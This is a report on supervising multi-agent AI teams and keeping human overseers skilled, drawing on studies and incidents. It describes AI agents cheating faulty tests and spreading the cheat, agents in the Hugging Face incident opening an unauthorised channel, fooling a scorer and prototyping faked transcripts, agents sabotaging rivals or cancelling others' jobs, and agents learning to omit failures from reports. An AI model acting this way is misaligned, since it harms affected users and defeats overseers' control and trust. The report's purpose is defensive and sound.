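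Authority also becomes unclear. A helper that wants to merge a doubtful pair may get a message that "the clerk has approved this", but it cannot tell whether the clerk did or the orchestrator guessed. Helpers also read each other's notes, so one helper's shortcut can spread to all of them. The clerk sees only a single line, "20 of 20 parts complete", which summarises 20 reports that may each leave something out.

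According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Even so, many companies are building larger teams of agents. Anita Srinivasan (2026) notes on a Berkeley law journal's blog that the specialised agents in such a team often come from different companies, while the liability rules now being written assume a single agent.

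### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents run by Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 16 years to watch everything the agents did, one agent at a time.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The researchers told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. They left the rest of the organisation to the agents. The agents coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes for each other and logged finished work. They submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

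Anthropic had learned from an earlier project why a team needs such a record. In September 2026 it published a proof of the same theorem. Dozens of agents had written the proof in 11 days under a researcher's direction. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. The finished proof had 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, where researchers helped build the platform.

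In the larger team, about 100 agents shared one machine, which ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. They then gave each agent its own machine.

Several safety controls worked together during the 1,000-agent run. The last column of the table lists gaps that follow from how each control works.

| Control | When it acts | What it can miss |
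|---|---|---|
| A sandbox without internet access for each agent | Throughout the run | Damage to the shared database or repository, which every agent can reach |
| A classifier that checks every shell command and file edit | Before the action | Harm built up from many steps that each look harmless |
| An offline monitor that reviews every action | After the action | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late to prevent the action |
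| A program that checks the proof | When an agent submits work | How the agents behaved while they produced the proof |

None of these controls requires a person to read each action, which no one could do at this scale. If each agent took 1,000 actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, there would be 4,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at a minute each would take a person 67 hours, more than twice as long as the run lasted.

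People still made the decisions that shaped the work. They chose the theorem and gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem itself and 59 milestones towards it. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the September proof, and they set the roles, the tools and the limits of the sandbox. Martin's claim that no researcher steered the team is therefore true of the 28.7 hours the agents worked but not of the planning. Compared with September, the new team used only a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, but this is less impressive than it looks because the supplied material gave the team a head start.

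The task was also unusually easy to supervise. A program can check every step of a proof, so it matters much less that people saw only a small part of the work. When Anthropic shared the September proof with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, he could say that it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. A team that builds a medical tool or a sales plan has no such checker, and its members may have to choose between conflicting goals.

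### When each agent leaves safety to another

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically on 12 tasks than the same model did alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, looked for the reason. The agents in this study built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

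The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, and a $1,000 average allows only 14 treatments. Each finished program therefore showed how its builders had weighed patients' lives against cost.

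In some runs, a single agent built the program. In others, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder, with all nine agents running on the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models.

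A stronger model does not always widen the gap. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A supervisor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone or from the team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. The coders on these teams mostly worked only on their own parts. Some who saw the harm said that another agent should fix it, or argued that it did not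 need fixing.

Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams on safety across the five models. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. This is good evidence for their explanation but does not prove it, because they could only observe these three behaviours, whereas they assigned the team structures at random.

They then tried to repair the teams. The table shows the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, over an unchanged team.

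| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Publish a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Name a lead and publish a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for ensuring that the whole program met the safety goal, and it could change any coder's files. It therefore had a reason to test the complete program and the power to fix the problems it found. A group chat lets agents raise problems but doesn't require any of them to look for problems. The group chat's average also covers very uneven results on the sepsis task, from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6.

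Mutual critique did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Nor did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the system's safety, which many managers would think of first. Presumably a coder who knows that seven others have the same duty can still leave the test to them.

The safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, helped in another way, without making agents test or notice more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part, which would explain why the specification and the lead worked best together.

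Relying on a lead alone is risky, since a lead added only 1.5 points on the news task. Diffusion of responsibility explained about 16 percent of the gap on that task, and even this could be chance. All the models came from one developer. The researchers also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, but a hospital might reasonably want a different balance between cost and missed cases. A person has to set that balance, and the specification is a good place to write it down.

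### One agent for each person

Those teams had a single employer, but colleagues who each bring their own agent to a shared budget or calendar want different outcomes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 simulated scenarios and up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

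| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to exchange messages | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
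| A group order or booking | Honoured a particular user's request about twice as often | | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

Many agents in the budget scenarios did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents, running on OpenAI's models and on Alibaba's Qwen, stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run.

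Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A supervisor who saw only the total would conclude that the team was doing well, even though one researcher's agent was cancelling another's work. Summaries for shared work should therefore report each person's results along with the total.

In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request that mattered, but in only 47 to 67 percent of cases did it have that request in view when ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders to see what would fix them. Rerunning them unchanged fixed 45.5 percent, and letting only a lead agent place the order fixed 47.4 percent, barely more. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 percent. A lead agent helps when nobody is setting priorities, but it can't act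 on a message it hasn't read.

The shared agent did well partly because it saw all the requests together. Real patients or rival companies may not want to reveal their requests to the same agent, so these results do not mean that everyone should share one agent. Paliskara and colleagues also point to products in which separate agents already meet, such as a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one cart.

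Conflict is sharper when only one agent can succeed. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's research, describes three copies of a Claude model that each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew about the others, so when their work kept disappearing, they assumed sabotage, and some locked their rivals out of the system. With one model, Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, in which the agents cleaned up, apologised and asked people to step in. That is a good ending, but a person could have prevented the fight by telling each agent about the other two.

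### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also learn bad habits from its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

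Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Ninety-four percent of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

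Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, a third of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team agents' instructions, 4 of 68 cheated. A deployer could easily write such a sentence without seeing any harm in it.

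Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so the 172 agents who then saw a teammate's cheat nearly always saw it marked as rejected, yet 59 of them cheated as well. Vaid suggests two explanations, which can both be true: an "accepted" label acts as permission, and the cheat itself shows the next agent a method that works.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others also cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

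Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which used only programming tasks with a faulty test, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a company.

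### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents spread a cheat that nobody had planted, and on a much larger scale. OpenAI was giving its agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California is now suing OpenAI over the incident. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for the work but accepted free use of the company's models.

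The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They used it to run joint projects to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 later took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

The supervisors were therefore wrong to picture the system as the 1,200 separate runs they had set up, because it was in fact one large organisation. METR found that some agents took part in experiments that put their own task at risk, because the results would help the others. Anyone who read only one such agent's transcript might have seen it making odd choices and failing. The purpose of those choices would have become clear only from the messages.

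The number of messages and the agents' speed made this harder. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take a person 194 hours, which is more than a week. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. Someone who reviewed the logs each morning could have arrived after the cheat was already in use.

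The agents also did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read them. They got as far as building working prototypes for faking the record of a tool call. This is a strong reason to keep logs where agents cannot edit them.

Even afterwards, with OpenAI's help, establishing what had happened was slow. The investigators planned to spend two days at the company but made three visits totalling six days, the last because they needed a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, which left out related incidents before and after it.

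The 1,000-agent proof team also had a shared channel, but its designers had built it themselves and routed all its traffic through a gateway outside the sandboxes. That seems wiser than assuming agents will never find a way to talk. A deployer that needs isolation should test for it, for example by leaving a harmless marked phrase in one agent's files and raising an alarm if it appears in another's.

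### What carries over from human organisations

Companies have long managed work that no one person can follow, and some of their methods suit agents too, because they don't depend on the workers being human. One is to name a single owner for the whole result, which ensures that somebody tests the assembled product. Another is to keep a shared ledger of tasks, so that a newcomer can see what is already done.

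An agent cannot take over all of a human manager's role. If an agent serving as safety lead approves a program that misses half the patients, it can't owe their families an explanation or pay them compensation. A person still has to answer for the decision to rely on the agent, and should look at its test results as well as its conclusion.

A second opinion from a copy of the same model loses much of its value because, as 新智元 points out, an error that one copy makes is likely to appear in all the copies at once. A reviewer built on a different model, or an ordinary program that compares totals, is a better check than another copy.

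Rejecting an agent's work where other agents can see it can also backfire. A manager who rejects a colleague's trick in front of the team expects the others to avoid it, but many of Vaid's agents copied the trick they saw rejected. It would be safer to remove rejected work from the record that other agents read and keep it in a log for people.

Deployers can also replace an agent once it has seen a cheat accepted, an option that no manager of people has. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

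In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from the Hugging Face attack and two other cases that a group of agents often behaves unsafely even when each agent behaves safely. A deployer therefore also can't assume that reliable agents will make a reasonably reliable team, as a manager usually can with employees. The deployer should test the team it intends to use, with the same number of agents, the same shared records and a few deliberately introduced faults.

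For the supplier list, all 20 helpers should get the clerk's rules without any rewording by the orchestrator. One helper should be responsible for the complete list and be able to reverse any other helper's merger. The software should still allow only mergers on the clerk's confirmed list, whichever agent asks and whatever approval it cites. Besides the usual checks on totals and failed actions, the clerk's screen should show any warning one helper sent another.

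## Keeping supervisors attentive and skilled

A warning on the clerk's screen helps only if the clerk can tell whether it matters. This clerk can tell because they spent years entering suppliers by hand, which is also how they knew about the haulage firm with two bank accounts. But agents now do that work, so the clerk will gradually get out of practice, and whoever takes over the job may never have entered suppliers by hand.

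### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can erode the skills people need to supervise it. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in often takes more skill than the routine job did, because something unusual is going wrong. But people keep a skill by practising it, and the machine now does the work that gave them practice. People who supervise a more reliable machine are therefore less prepared when it does fail. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

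Suppose the clerk reviews 30 payments a day, or 630 in a month of 21 working days. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the clerk sees about six errors a month and remembers what they look like. If a better agent gets only one in 5,000 wrong, the clerk sees an error about once every eight months.

The company may still be better off. Suppose the clerk used to catch 80 percent of the errors and, out of practice, now catches 30 percent. About 15 errors a year used to get past the clerk, and now only one does. But the company is at risk if it still relies on the clerk to catch a rare error that could ruin it.

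### Six hours of agent work for each human hour

Few companies have measured how much agent work their staff now have to follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the company's agents in interactive sessions, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a ratio of 19 to one in the research departments.

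The six-to-one ratio compares agents' hours with employees' hours, so it does not mean that each employee watches six agents all day. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agents' hours include the time of any helpers they start, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. The employees' hours are the number of employees times 40 a week. If one request from an employee starts 12 helpers that each work for half an hour, it adds six agent hours.

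Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
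| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours of reading corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens per person per week. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent ten of them reading would get through about 2 percent of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, and the figures are rough because code takes longer to read than prose, but they are enough to rule out reading everything as a method of oversight.

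The agents spent about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting. They needed people to give instructions, confirm results or choose the next step, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

That is plausible, but the waiting time is weak evidence for it. If an agent works for six minutes and then waits 24 minutes for an answer, the session is 80 percent idle whether the person spent the wait studying the changes, helping another agent or eating lunch. Hochstein also notes that the study does not discuss whether agents' idle time matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little. A manager who saw the idle time as waste could reduce it fastest by getting people to approve work without reading it.

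Employees responded to the large volume of output by putting more effort into managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". They wrote specifications for teams of agents, had some agents review others, and built dashboards to monitor them. The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29 percent. Agents don't distinguish well between urgent and trivial requests. An engineer compared them to children who sound as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. So one employee built an agent to sort the requests of other agents.

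An automatic classifier produced the 22 percent figure from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The figure is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes it as the share of time employees spend managing agents. People also manage agents by reading and in meetings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from the company's growth.

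Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and it released no raw data. Its employees also feel pressure to use Claude for everything, which staff at an ordinary accounting firm would not. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, and finds that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around AI. So the change is not confined to Anthropic, but interviews with customers cannot show whether the ratio elsewhere is six to one or the reverse.

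In the workforce study, engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and part of the project. This offers limited reassurance, because people reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault. The rate would not reflect errors that an overloaded reviewer misses.

### How supervising may wear down a supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, people need knowledge of the subject, a critical attitude and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. But someone who uses agents all day looks for evidence and works through hard problems less often, so all three weaken. The supervisor then relies more on quick impressions, hands more work to agents and gets even less practice.

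Supervisors can lose both their skill and their awareness of what is going on. Skill fades over months or years, as when the clerk forgets what a false invoice looks like. Awareness can fade within minutes, even in an expert. Mitchell and colleagues treat both losses as parts of one decline, but different evidence supports each, and different remedies help.

The argument that AI erodes people's skills mostly concerns those who use it, with less attention to whether supervising it does the same harm. The argument applies much better to a clerk who clicks "approve" 300 times a day than to one who investigates three doubtful payments, because the clerk who investigates is still practising a skill.

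Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared that working with agents would erode the deeper skills they needed both to write code and to criticise it. In one case, Claude proposed a solution whose danger only someone with experience would have seen. A security engineer described it as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest.

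The problem is harder for newcomers, who have no experience to begin with. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the foundations they need to supervise the agent. At Anthropic, the share of new technical employees who were junior fell from 27 to 9 percent between early 2025 and 2026. Hochstein points out that if the rest of the industry does the same, it will eventually run out of senior engineers too.

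### What the studies of skill loss found

The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

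The 95 percent interval for that drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it could be small or very large. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and the workload or something else may have changed over those months. Still, the doctors were experienced. The tool only highlighted parts of an image while the doctor carried out the examination. An agent takes over far more of the work, so its supervisor may lose more practice. But the study measured how well doctors did the task themselves, and a supervisor may judge a payment well without being quick at making one.

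*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence, partly because it did not study supervision. Its 54 participants wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. Those who used the language model showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but this may simply mean that their task was easier. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they changed conditions, and that is too few to establish a lasting loss.

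An older experiment by Endsley and Kiris, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), comes closer to supervision. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, which then failed. People who had left more of the task to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to their watching instead of taking part. The result concerns awareness within a session, since the participants had no time to lose a skill. It suggests that the clerk who helps write the plan will notice trouble sooner than one who only receives the finished list.

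Pilots also have trouble catching a machine's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professionals made errors around 55 percent of the time even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the machine's mistake. Pilots in a simulator know which instruments to check, but an agent's supervisor may first have to find out where the relevant information is.

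Together, these studies make it likely that relying heavily on agents causes people to lose some skill and awareness. None of the studies followed people over months of supervising agents, so nobody knows how quickly or how far these decline.

### Training on tired approvals

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how inattentive supervisors could make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of the results. If a developer counts a tired person's approval as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve.

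Suppose an agent can either mention a failed step in its report or leave it out. Attentive and tired supervisors both approve 80 percent of the reports that mention the step. When reports omit it, tired supervisors approve 95 percent, but attentive supervisors approve only 60 percent because they ask about the missing step.

| Share of supervisors who are tired | Frank reports approved | Smooth reports approved | What training favours |
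|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 80% | 67% | Frank reports |
| Two in three | 80% | 83% | Smooth reports |

In the second case the agent learns to write smooth reports. These are easier to skim, so more supervisors stop reading closely, and the next round of training makes the reports smoother still. This can happen without anyone at the developer wanting it, because approval no longer measures what the developer meant it to measure, which is correct work that somebody has scrutinised.

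These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They cite evidence for separate links, such as research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, but not for an agent that has completed the whole loop. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which could weaken the loop, but Mitchell and colleagues object that it also weakens people's power to correct a model. They would use approvals in training only if the developer checks them against an independent measure of how carefully people were looking.

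### Will people adapt, or better tools solve it?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will get used to agents in the way they learned when to trust a search engine. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite people's own reports of fading attention, but only from two blogs and an anonymous Reddit post.

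People adapt, but not always by checking more. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, one engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had at first used only for unfamiliar routes and now follow even on their daily commute. This habit is sensible when the app is nearly always right and a wrong turn wastes five minutes, but less sensible with an agent that can delete a database.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that supervisors mainly lack good tools, such as clearer explanations and richer logs. But an explanation helps only if the supervisor reads it critically, and critical reading is one of the abilities at risk. No screen design can keep someone attentive after six hours of approving payments, or make up for not understanding the business.

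This reply applies to tools that give people more to look at, but not to tools that need no attention, such as narrow credentials, or to an automated reviewer that catches far more dangerous commands than people do. There is little point in training people hard for a check that software does better. The clerk's practice is most useful where software cannot get the answer, such as when judging whether a supplier on the telephone really has changed banks.

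### Staying attentive

One of the more than 20 remedies Mitchell and colleagues list is to have supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. The evidence for it is fairly good. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait for it. People followed bad advice less often under these designs, taken together, than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation.

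The participants least liked the designs that helped most, so a company that judges designs by user satisfaction will probably remove them. The method also takes time. A clerk could write down the usual amount of a supplier's invoice before opening a €40,000 payment, but would not keep doing this for 30 payments a day.

Reviewing in batches interrupts supervisors less often. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the supervisor reviews it all together. The clerk might review 15 payments at 11:00 and 15 at 15:00 instead of interrupting other work 30 times. Supervisors can also see patterns in a batch that they could miss in single prompts, such as three new suppliers with the same account number. But batching only works for actions that can wait, and there is little evidence for it. One of the two sources that Mitchell and colleagues cite is an anonymous online guide to working with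 coding agents.

Researchers have studied breaks for longer. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), Helton and Russell found that people who had been watching for rare signals recovered better with a rest than with a different task. This suggests that moving the clerk from approving payments to reading logs would help less than a rest. But rest has limits, since even the fresh testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let most of the dangerous commands through.

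Doing some of the work by hand may restore attention as well. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a flight simulation had to notice when an automatic engine monitor failed while they did two other tasks themselves. Everyone missed many failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes. After handing it back, they noticed significantly more failures than those who had never taken over. This supports rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. However, failures in the simulation looked alike, while an agent's mistakes are more varied.

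### Staying skilled

Mitchell and colleagues want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI, because ten minutes of manual work will not preserve a skill for years. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots, who must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It recommends that organisations require the practice, because people under pressure to produce will skip it if it is optional.

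The clerk could process ten invoices a week from start to finish before seeing what the agent did with them, which would take an hour at six minutes each. Any difference between their results reveals a mistake by the clerk or the agent. A new clerk could do this for several weeks before approving anything. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to practise, but it did not test whether practice helps. None of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe establishes how many invoices are enough.

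Skilled reviewers may not use their skill if doing so works against their own interests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that companies drop targets that reward sheer volume. If a clerk's bonus depends on how many invoices go out by Friday, every refusal costs the clerk money. The recommendation follows Sterz and colleagues' reasoning about role conflicts, and both rest on conceptual arguments. It is easy to apply to payments but hard to apply when a programmer works alone with an agent. A team can at least have a second person review changes that could do serious harm.

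Breaks, rotation and separate roles have a practical advantage over writing down one's own view first, because they are set by a manager or a timetable and so still work when the supervisor's judgement has already declined. European law will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained people, but it largely lets deployers choose among such methods.

### Planted errors

A company can plant mistakes to test whether its supervisors still notice them. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software could similarly mix an invented invoice with a false bank account into the clerk's real ones. The software must block the payment even if the clerk approves it, and tell the clerk afterwards that the invoice was a test.

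Suppose the clerk catches 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75 percent. With only 20 errors, luck can have a large effect on the result. A clerk whose true rate was 51 percent would still catch 15 or more in about one of every 40 tests of this size, and a clerk whose true rate was 91 percent would catch 15 or fewer about as rarely. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 51 to 91 percent, so the clerk may be missing anywhere from one in eleven such errors to half of them.

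The company should be slow to compare clerks by how many planted errors they catch. A clerk who catches 18 of 20 looks better than one who catches 15, but if both had a true catch rate of about 82 percent, their scores would still differ by three or more roughly three times in ten. Testing a clerk on 200 errors gives a more precise estimate, and catching 150 of them would narrow the likely range for the clerk's true rate to about 68 to 81 percent. But with one planted error among each day's 30 payments, 20 errors take a month and 200 take most of a year, during which the clerk's skill may change. Pooling the results of ten clerks gives an estimate for the whole office much sooner.

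Even an exact detection rate would apply only to the kind of error that somebody thought to plant. Clerks who know that one payment in 30 is false will probably also look harder than they would for one real error in 5,000 payments, so the rate overstates how well they catch real errors. It is still the most direct measure available, because it is the only one that compares the supervisor's answer with a known truth.

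### Surveillance and gamed measures

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several other signs of fading attention that a company could track in its software. Reviews may get shorter while approvals stay the same, or take no longer when the work gets more complicated. The supervisor may disagree with the agent less and less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are high.

All of these signs are ambiguous. The clerk may approve faster because the screen has improved, or refuse less often because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors help distinguish these explanations from inattention. If review time halves but the clerk still catches as many planted errors as before, there is less cause for concern.

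Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager may later use them to decide who gets promoted. They also mention Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. If the company requires the clerk to spend at least a minute on every payment, the clerk can leave the window open and look at something else. If it expects the clerk to refuse 5 percent of payments, the clerk can refuse a few harmless invoices to reach that figure. Colleagues can warn each other about this week's planted invoice.

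These problems get worse the more the company punishes people for bad results. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. A clerk who expects such help after a bad week has less reason to hide it. The company could agree these responses with its staff beforehand, show individual results only to the person concerned, and give managers the figures for the whole office.

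## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

A company can plant errors to measure how well its people check an agent's work. It also has to decide how much of that work people should check, and the right amount may change as the agent builds up a record or the developer replaces its model.

### Grading autonomy by the person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column applies the scale to the supplier list.

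| Level and role | What the user does | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Picks two records and asks the agent to compare them |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part | Edits the plan and does the hardest mergers |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot take over | Tells the agent how to treat shared tax numbers |
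| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Allows or refuses the doubtful mergers |
| 5. Observer | Reads the log and can shut the agent down | Sees the list when it is finished |

The agent drafts a plan at both levels 3 and 4. At level 3 it asks for comments and revises the plan, while at level 4 it only shows the plan. An observer has less control than most people who are "on the loop", because they can switch the agent off but can't correct its course.

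The names of the levels can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one that uses "consultant" at level 2 to describe the AI system rather than the user. A company that uses the term in its policy should specify which of the two it means.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. A high level of autonomy is not dangerous in itself, since an agent that can only use a calculator might work unattended without endangering anyone.

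### Why the action matters as well as the agent

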